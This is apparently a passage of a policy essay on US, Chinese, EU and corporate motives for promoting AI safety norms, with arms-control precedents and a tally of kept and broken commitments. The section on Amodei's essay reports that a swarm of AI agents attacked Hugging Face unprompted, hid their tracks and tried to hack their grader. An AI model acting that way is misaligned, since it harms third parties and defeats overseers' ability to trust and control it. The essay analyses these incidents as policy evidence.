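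Compliance got worse in the 1980s. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one, and admitted in 1989 that this broke the treaty. *National Security Decision Directive 260*, in the U.S. State Department's records, sets out President Reagan's findings in early 1987. It calls the radar a violation. It also makes five other findings on missile defence, none stronger than a probable breach, and describes the evidence for most of them as ambiguous or insufficient. Reagan had already announced in May 1986 that the United States would stop observing the limits on missiles and bombers, and it exceeded them that November. Until then, it had followed the Interim Agreement for years after it expired, and SALT II without ever ratifying it.

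By the late 1990s, many of the Americans who had valued the ABM Treaty for the advantage it gave the United States thought their technology was ready and wanted to build missile defences against smaller powers. President Clinton tried to amend the treaty, Russia refused, and in December 2001 George W. Bush announced the withdrawal that ended it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* presents this as the natural end of the bargain for those supporters. The treaty lasted as long as it did because it also satisfied people who thought missile defences were dangerous, and it failed when the supporters who wanted an advantage no longer needed it.

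### Agreements meant to divide an alliance

A government can also use an arms agreement to set two other countries against each other, which political scientists call a wedge strategy. Crawford and Vu (2021), in *Arms Control as Wedge Strategy*, argue that these agreements can change how allies see threats, how much they trust each other and what they think their commitments are worth. They trace this motive in three negotiations, beginning with the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where a treaty among four powers replaced Britain's alliance with Japan.

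The second case in *Arms Control and Great-Power Politics* (Crawford and Vu, 2020) is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited all nuclear tests except those underground. From 1961, President Kennedy tried to interest the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in holding back China's nuclear programme. China and the Soviet Union were increasingly hostile allies, and Khrushchev at first did not want to be blamed for a break between them. Kennedy's officials offered to limit West Germany's nuclear ambitions in return. In May 1963 the American negotiator William Foster told the Senate that a test ban would "have a divisive effect on Sino-Soviet relations" even if China stayed out.

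China understood this. In July Deng Xiaoping, then a senior party official, accused Moscow of joining the Americans to limit China's choices. Khrushchev went ahead anyway, and the Soviet, American and British foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August. Moscow used it to isolate China by recruiting as many other countries as it could. China refused to join and tested its first bomb the following year.

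The test ban treaty probably worsened the quarrel between China and the Soviet Union, but their alliance was already breaking up. A CIA report called the effect a "by-product", and Kennedy had other reasons to want a test ban, including public alarm about radioactive fallout. Although the United States also wanted to divide the Soviet Union from China, both superpowers followed the treaty's main rule and stopped testing in the atmosphere. A Reagan directive did accuse the Soviet Union of letting radioactive material escape from underground tests. China would probably have refused a test ban from anyone, since it was about to build a bomb.

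Moscow tried the same strategy in SALT. After its 1969 border conflict with China, it feared an alliance between China and the United States. Early in the talks, Soviet negotiators proposed that the superpowers cooperate against nuclear provocations by a third country. One of Kissinger's assistants called this "an alliance against China", and Washington turned it down. Soviet negotiators became more flexible after an American table tennis team visited China in April 1971. Crawford and Vu conclude that SALT delayed closer relations between Washington and Beijing, though few Soviet documents are available. The two countries still established full relations at the end of the decade.

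The United States therefore signed the agreement knowing that the Soviet Union was using it against a potential American partner. It could do so because the agreement was useful anyway and American negotiators had refused the one clause that would have served only the Soviet purpose.

### What happens when the promoter's interest changes?

The rules on bribery, hacking and nuclear missiles applied to both sides in similar or identical words. The main exception was the Interim Agreement, which gave the Soviet Union higher missile limits. The United States benefited mostly because of circumstances outside the text, since its companies already had to avoid bribery, it had more commercial secrets to protect, and it expected to win a competition in technology. The similar terms made the rules easier for other governments to accept, because they could not easily object to the rule itself, only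 to what the United States might gain from it.

Self-interest also led the United States to pay for the prosecutors, investigators and satellites used to enforce the rules. In the bribery case at least, a promoter with purer motives and less at stake might have achieved less.

The rules' dependence on American interests was also a weakness. The United States relaxed its bribery enforcement when its leaders decided that the law was hurting American companies, and it left the ABM Treaty when it wanted missile defences. Rivals were largely right to suspect that Washington would keep these rules only while they were useful. But this suspicion seems to have caused little of the cheating. China had a commercial reason to steal secrets whatever it thought of American motives, and the Soviet Union mostly kept to agreements that it believed the Americans were trying to exploit.

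The rules differed more in what they left behind. The 2015 promise created no institution that could establish who had hacked whom, so little supported it once relations between the two governments deteriorated. The ABM Treaty had good verification, but it needed both parties and ended when one left. The bribery convention has the best chance of outlasting its promoter's interest, because its members have their own laws and prosecutors. Some members, like France, built these up partly because they resented the Americans enforcing the rules in their place.

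## Who promotes AI safety norms, and what do they stand to gain?

The United States was the main promoter of the rules on bribery, hacking and nuclear missiles. AI safety norms have more promoters, including companies. The American and Chinese governments both have proposals, the European Union has passed a law, smaller countries host summits, and firms that build the most powerful models have asked governments to restrain the whole industry. Each would gain something if the rest of the world agreed with it.

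### The United States government

President Trump has mostly treated AI safety rules as a threat to American leadership. In September 2026, he said "Whoever wins AI wins" and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). He thinks stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said in a June speech that America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

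The administration objects most strongly to global rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The United States had been friendlier to the UN under President Biden. It sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, and China was among the many co-sponsors.

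American companies lead the field and most UN members have no comparable firms, so a global body could restrict American firms with little harm to the governments voting for the restrictions. That gives Washington a selfish reason to oppose such a body. A more principled objection is that many of those governments censor their own citizens and might use a safety body to control what AI models output.

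Washington's own proposals are narrow, and it makes them directly to Beijing. After Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September 2026, the two sides agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Bessent repeated in October that the United States would propose a warning system, according to Stan (2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

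Such a system would require little of the United States beyond admitting some embarrassing failures to a rival. The United States might gain information about China as well as safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue talks would show Washington how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable. Chinese officials can also read this argument, which gives them a reason to disclose less.

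Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries discussed guardrails while Trump was publicly rejecting them. This is the best evidence of sincere concern. A government that tells voters the danger is exaggerated gains little at home by negotiating about it, so at least some officials probably think the danger is real.

### China

China promotes global AI governance much more enthusiastically. In 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative, in 2024 a plan to help other countries develop AI, and in July 2025 a Global AI Governance Action Plan, three days after the Trump administration issued a plan for winning the AI race. The Action Plan supports a central role for the UN, and China also proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries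 build AI, with more than 140 co-sponsors. These proposals focus more on access to the technology than on limits on it.

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that China is using governance to gain markets and weaken American companies. They describe three ways Chinese rules could spread:

- Standards bodies: Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards organisations in 2025, many of them on AI and the internet.
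- Regional agreements: China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations agreed in September 2025 to launch an AI safety network.
- Infrastructure: Chinese firms have invested in or contracted for more than $22 billion of digital projects in 106 countries since 2017. A government that buys Chinese equipment and takes Chinese advice may find it convenient to copy Chinese rules.

Wong and Fedasiuk worry about what those rules contain. One Chinese standard tells developers to sample 4,000 items from any source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 per cent are "illegal and negative", a category that includes politically sensitive material. If other countries copied this standard, Chinese models would already comply, while an American company would have to build a separate version, leave the market or help with censorship.

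The commercial logic is convincing, but much of the argument is a forecast. The examples of Chinese rules spreading are mostly agreements and announcements, including one of joint standards with Laos and Cambodia. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge a debate over whether China's many proposals to standards bodies bring real influence, and allow that its engagement may have been more performance than substance. Their main worry is political censorship, which has little to do with whether an AI system might escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. A government could reject China's rules on speech and still accept a Chinese proposal on those risks.

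China's international proposals would require it to give up little. They favour sharing technology, which China wants from the United States, and open models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies are strong in open models, and President Xi Jinping has presented China as a pioneer of them. Accepting a rule against releasing the most dangerous models openly would be a real sacrifice for China. In China, developers must register their models before launch and follow strict rules on content, but Wong and Fedasiuk say officials have so far judged model safety mainly by whether it protects the regime.

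Evidence of sincere alarm has grown stronger. In 2026, the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

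The essay is about global governance, so it may partly serve China's diplomacy, and it doesn't commit the government to any policy. But *Qiushi* tells party officials what the leadership considers acceptable to think. A warning there that AI could end humanity makes it harder for them to dismiss the subject as an American trick, and it applies to Chinese developers as much as to any others.

### The European Union

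The EU has gone further than either power in turning AI safety into law. Its AI Act took effect in August 2024, though its duties start in stages. It covers any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act exempts military uses, which include some of the most dangerous ones.

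Few of the most powerful models are European, so the heaviest duties fall mainly on foreign companies. The EU also hopes that other countries will copy its law, which would spare European firms from learning several sets of rules. American critics see this as a way for a region with few leading AI companies to regulate those of other countries. Wong and Fedasiuk, for instance, write that neither the Chinese nor the European approach is friendly to American companies.

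But the AI Act also burdens Europeans. Apple has said it delayed live translation and other features in the EU because of a different law, the Digital Markets Act, and the AI Act could cause similar delays. The AI Act also binds European developers such as the French company Mistral. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models during negotiations over the act, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some of the act's other requirements, partly to help European firms compete. The Commission would have had little reason to propose this if the rules hurt only foreigners.

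### Middle powers

Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and India have less power to impose rules and have mostly tried to bring others together. Britain held the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, invited China, and set up a government institute to test new models. In 2025, Singapore gathered researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research. In February 2026, India hosted a summit called the "AI Impact Summit", a name that reflected its greater interest in what AI could do for development.

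These countries gain prestige, a say in how others build AI, and perhaps some investment. They give up little, because few of them have companies near the front of the race. Canada was in much the same position when it promoted the landmine ban. Their concern is easy to believe, since an accident in California or Hangzhou could harm them and they don't control how companies there build AI. They are also less likely than a superpower to use a safety rule against a rival. But unlike the landmine campaigners, they can't go ahead without the great powers, because the United States and China are building most of the dangerous AI.

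### The companies

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI research done by AI could advance too fast for humans to control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that research if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They pointed out that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

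Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has campaigned for safety rules more than most of its competitors, usually while also campaigning for an American lead over China. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it urged governments to pay more attention to three issues. It said that democracies had to lead in AI, partly by controlling the supply of chips, and that international talks had to address the technology's security risks and the economic disruption it could cause. In Senate testimony that December, Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up.

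Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has opposed his own government on chip sales to China. In January 2026, as Trump was easing restrictions to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors there, Amodei compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In an essay that June, he counted chip controls among the policies safety advocates had pursued because they kept options open. In the same essay, he also asked democracies to lead and coordinate on AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

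Anthropic also has a lot of money at stake. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company was winning the AI race, preparing to list its shares and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Chinese models threaten that business because they are much cheaper. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic's models cost dozens of times as much to use as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Amodei's safety proposals are both policy recommendations and a way to build the company's credibility with investors.

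### Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026

Less than two weeks before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, but two developments had since changed his mind.

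The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Nearly 700 of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then covered their tracks, according to Imran Khalid's *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026). The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading their performance. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He said similar but less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

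He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. They would need government help, because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult.
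3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that slowing AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China. But he also wanted the United States to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, stop smugglers, and limit Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He predicted that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, as quoted in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

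In Amodei's argument, the requests for cooperation and for restrictions depend on each other, though they could seem contradictory. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains the premise that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. If the American lead were six months, American companies could spend about six extra months on safety before a Chinese developer caught up. Amodei thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. That would require a longer lead, which fewer chips for China might provide.

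This is a serious argument, but a Chinese reader would quickly notice a weakness. If American companies used their whole lead for safety work, they would have no lead left. Amodei instead wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". China cannot know whether the companies would use the extra months for safety work or to stay ahead. Bauschard adds that a very large lead could itself be dangerous. Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or American AI projects while they still could.

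Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who run competing AI companies, endorsed the essay. Trump rejected calls to slow down. Some American critics thought the plan was too kind to Beijing, as Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

### The replies from China

On Monday 14 September, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). This was fairly restrained and left room for the coming summit. The commerce ministry was harsher. Stan reports that it called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", and observes that the ministry was treating a chief executive's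 blog post as White House policy. At the time, the White House was rejecting the essay's main proposal.

The state-run *Global Times* had already published an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". It said Amodei's real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance. It also argued that leaving China out would raise the risk of humans losing control of AI, so it accepted that the risk was real even as it attacked the essay. Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Targeting China's AI: America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script") argued that the proposal was disguised as a campaign against "involution", a Chinese term for exhausting and pointless competition.

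Chinese specialists gave more detailed reasons in interviews that People's Daily Online republished from the *Global Times*. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said a company becomes "strategic infrastructure" when it persuades people that its product will decide the future of civilisation, which raises its value and keeps competitors out. Liu also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

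Some of this suspicion predated the essay. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. On 30 August, the account published an attack on Anthropic that began with Amodei's promises of a "stunningly beautiful" future (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026).

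The hostility extends beyond official media. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) describes a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves, and who compared Anthropic controlling it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Zhang finds the comparison abhorrent but reports that most of the online reaction supported Liu. This worries her because Chinese AI researchers know their American counterparts better than almost anyone else in China does. Such views could also affect any safety agreement, which would rely on people like Liu to carry it out.

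### Chips and copied models

The essay appeared during two older disputes. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them. American officials justify this mainly by the military uses of AI, but the restrictions also hold back China's commercial developers. Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety even looks like if the United States is also restricting China's access to computing power.

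Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China complicated the American position. It is odd to relax export controls for the sake of trade if the chips threaten national security, and if they don't, China has more reason to think the controls were always about competition. American officials disagree among themselves, but a foreign government can't easily tell that disagreement from insincerity.

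The other dispute is about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers and can then match some of that model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. On 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei's essay, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. The Next Web reported that the agencies named six firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, said that many AI companies use the technique, and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

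Both governments have a point. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones. Distillation may also be unsafe, because a copy may pick up dangerous abilities without the original developer's safeguards. But a rule against copying stronger models barely affects the company with the strongest one. It resembles the American proposal of 1925 to ban exports of poison gas, which would have left all the gas with the countries that made it. Amodei's request for a crackdown on distillation therefore made his essay look more like a commercial complaint, whatever its merits.

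Restricting access to a dangerous model has a similar effect. In 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on an unprecedented scale. Keeping such a model from hostile users is a reasonable precaution. But The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* reports that Chinese officials saw Mythos as a possible weapon and asked why Anthropic would not let China use it for normal purposes. They could reasonably worry that American companies would use it to repair their own systems while Chinese systems stayed exposed.

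### Is safety a pretext?

The case against Anthropic rests on how its public proposals serve its interests, and an entirely cynical company in its position could have made most of them. Anthropic is the leading company, so a slowdown that applied to everyone could preserve its position. Chip controls and distillation rules would hurt its cheapest competitors. Its warnings also advertise its products, since a model that might take over the internet must be powerful. Its insistence that China is dangerous makes it more important to Washington, as several Chinese commentators argue in the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*.

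The offer to let outside evaluators in is the proposal that fits this explanation least well. Evaluators could embarrass Anthropic or delay a release just as it is trying to sell shares, and the company made the offer before any competitor had to match it. Taking those risks is some evidence of sincerity, though the risks are modest. Anthropic also gave up some customers when it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. That is better evidence of its sincerity about China than about safety.

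The employees' statement is further evidence, because so many people from competing companies are unlikely to have signed it to help Anthropic sell shares. But signing was easy, and the signatories asked only for the option to slow down. The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence, because it happened regardless of anyone's motives and embarrassed an American company. It also weakens part of Amodei's case. As Khalid points out, no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved, so the attack is a better reason to restrain American companies than to restrict Chinese ones.

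Zhang thinks Chinese observers underestimate how sincere the Americans are. Last summer she told a Chinese acquaintance in the field that Amodei believes in liberal democracy, expects AI to give enormous power to whoever leads, and therefore wants democracies to lead. He found this almost too simple to be true. She thinks political analysts in Beijing study company accounts and opinion polls for signs of a coordinated plot and often miss the Americans' convictions and the quarrels among them.

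She is probably right, but removing the suspicion of hypocrisy would not solve Amodei's problem. If he sincerely thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, he wants China to stay behind. A Chinese official who accepted every word of the essay would still have a good reason to oppose the chip controls in it. Only different terms could reduce this conflict of interest.

The same official might still accept the warning about AI itself, and the *Qiushi* essay suggests that part of the Chinese leadership already does. The rest would find the warning more convincing if American companies accepted a slowdown first. Amodei has since published a second essay proposing principles for legislation, including outside evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Congress passed such a law, it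 would bind Anthropic and its American competitors whether or not China agreed.

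## Have governments kept the AI commitments they have made?

Governments had been making promises about AI for almost three years when Amodei published his essay. There are very few clear cases of a government breaking one, but this is weaker evidence of good faith than it sounds, because most of the promises are either too vague for anyone to judge whether they were kept or concern military work so secret that outsiders couldn't detect a breach.

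### The summit declarations

Twenty-eight governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's summit in November 2023. They agreed that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, and said they would study the risks together and meet again. They have done both. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and an international group of scientists now reports on AI safety with British support. But the declaration did not specify what a government should do about a dangerous model, so it contains no commitment on that point to keep or break.

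Ministers at the Seoul summit of May 2024 set a goal that was easier to check. They aimed to propose thresholds before the next summit, defined as levels of ability at which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards. China did not sign their statement. The Paris summit of February 2025 adopted no thresholds, and by then several governments had lost interest in the subject.

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how governments have backed away from earlier commitments. At the Paris summit, the United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, and Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not study bias, although it had promised in 2023 to do so. The United States also renamed its institute and gave it the new task of guarding against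 burdensome foreign regulation. The G7, a group of rich democracies, produced a code of conduct in 2023 that asked developers to test models for biological threats, but its 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety".

Kraus attributes much of this to the Trump administration, but also to lobbying, competition with China and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. France's resistance to strict rules for general-purpose models, for example, began a year before Trump's election. Some cooperation continued, including joint testing by several of the institutes and a first AI dialogue between Britain and China.

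Governments do not break a promise by refusing to sign a statement or by losing interest in a voluntary code. Britain's decision on bias comes closer to breaking one, although Britain had made that promise unilaterally.

Later texts committed governments to even less. In February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations adopted a declaration in New Delhi on inclusive, human-centred AI, but it contains no duties that anyone could monitor. The UN General Assembly's unanimous agreement in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI was easier to verify, and the panel now exists. These commitments are all voluntary. The main exception is a Council of Europe treaty on AI, which binds only the states that ratify it. The United States signed the treaty in 2024 after seeking exemptions for private companies.

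### Promises about military AI

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, where about sixty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action". The United States also launched its own declaration there. Countries that endorse the declaration agree that their armed forces should review the legality of AI weapons, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than fifty countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

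*International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) reports that critics faulted both texts for failing to define "responsible" AI. A government could apply the word to almost any system it wanted to build. Sweijs and Romansky argue that a norm spreads more easily if states can accept it, check it and enforce it. These texts were easy to accept largely because nobody could check or enforce them. Armed forces review their weapons in private, so a government could endorse the American declaration and skip the reviews without drawing complaints.

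Even so, support from the great powers has fallen. China declined to sign the document from the second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, but the United States and China did not.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi reached a narrower agreement, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". No computer has launched a nuclear weapon since, but few people thought either government planned to allow it. The United States had already required human control for at least two years, so the promise did not require it to change its policy.

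The statement also leaves out much of the danger. If an AI system mistook a cloud formation for a missile attack and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, as the statement requires, but would base it on the system's error. Lonergan (2026) similarly argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that bringing AI into military decisions creates new risks even if neither country gives it full control of nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot see how far either country has brought AI into these decisions.

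### The incident channel of September 2026

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, but the talks lapsed after Trump took office. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to try again, Chow reports. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Bessent kept chip controls out of the alert system proposal he made to Chinese officials on 20 September. China accepted within a week.

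*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical statements that the two governments issued after Xi's visit to Washington. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and schedules the next exchange for "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "in November 2026".

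Neither statement defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, or specifies whether a government must report failures at private companies. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face seems an obvious candidate for reporting, but Washington could argue that it had no duty to tell Beijing because the attack neither came from China nor targeted it.

Trump sounded unenthusiastic about the subject. On the day he received Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Roytburg reports that hours later Xi stood beside him and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

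By 10 November, Bessent was more ambitious, saying he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said they had agreed to set up the incident channel, but not that it worked.

The deadline for the next exchange has passed. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, and if that counts as the exchange, both governments kept their promise. But neither the Chinese report of the meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mentions a separate session of the dialogue or any use of the channel.

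Lonergan calls the channel a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals avoid misreading each other. She thinks it is a mistake to judge it as arms control, because it limits nothing and has no means of verification or enforcement. The test of a confidence-building measure is whether officials use it in a crisis. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A government would at least know that its call had been refused, but it might not learn of an incident that the other side never reported.

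### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways:

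- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is short for super intelligence);
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The three rules differ in scope. The first covers every military decision, down to a single shot. Warships in both navies carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would react too slowly. Both countries might therefore already be breaking this rule, depending on what counts as AI. The second covers only major actions. The third covers only the launch of an operation, and would let drones choose their own targets once a person had sent them into battle. None of the three defines "involved", so an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute would count as involved despite exercising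 little judgement.

The Chinese account doesn't mention military decisions. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the state news agency Xinhua reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view of what should happen, but says that the two sides "agreed" to draw up a plan for stable relations, so the different wording on AI may be deliberate. The only view on AI it attributes to Trump is a call for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

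Xi's phrase was not new either. The Chinese account of the September summit had already said that AI "must be kept under human control". Chinese officials may have agreed to more in private than they made public, or Bessent may have described a general remark as a specific agreement. Either way, if an American official accused China of breaking the Shenzhen understanding, China could reply that it had only endorsed a principle.

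Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice. Neither has described any way to check compliance. Both may well comply, but the understanding would deserve little credit, since few generals want a machine to be able to start a war without them anyway.

### The chip rule that took effect the same day

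Four days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department's export control office announced new limits on China's access to American chips. Chinese companies could avoid the existing controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre now needs an American licence to use advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting.

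Poor communication between parts of the government probably does not explain this. According to BIS (2026), the office that issued the rule, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Bessent runs the Treasury, so the official who announced the understanding on military AI also had a large part in the new chip controls.

Bessent saw no contradiction. He said that competition had "nothing to do with" keeping humans involved in major operations, and that American laboratories had to stay ahead because hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials who already thought American talk of safety was a cover for containment would have found support for this in the same interview.

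The timing probably had more to do with events in Washington than in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that officials were under pressure over chips reaching China illegally, and that Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy. Democrats had also won control of Congress and were likely to investigate.

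The meeting went ahead anyway and was friendly. This is modest evidence that China will discuss AI safety while the United States restricts its access to chips, at least when the talks require little of either side. Leaving chips out of the September proposal may have helped, since the two governments could agree to talk without first settling that dispute.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, Patrick (2026) reported in July that the United States had cut back the summit's official agenda. Any news on AI therefore seems more likely to come from the two leaders than from the G20 as a whole. Even a short published text in English and Chinese would be a real advance on Shenzhen.

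### Kept, broken or too vague to test

| Commitment | United States | China | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Promoted it | Has not endorsed it | Too vague, and conduct is secret |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Kept on meetings and research, otherwise too vague |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Missed its aim of proposing thresholds |
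| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | No known breach, but conduct is secret |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | Too vague |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | No public sign of use |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Describes a rule on military decisions | Describes a general principle | Too vague, and conduct is secret |

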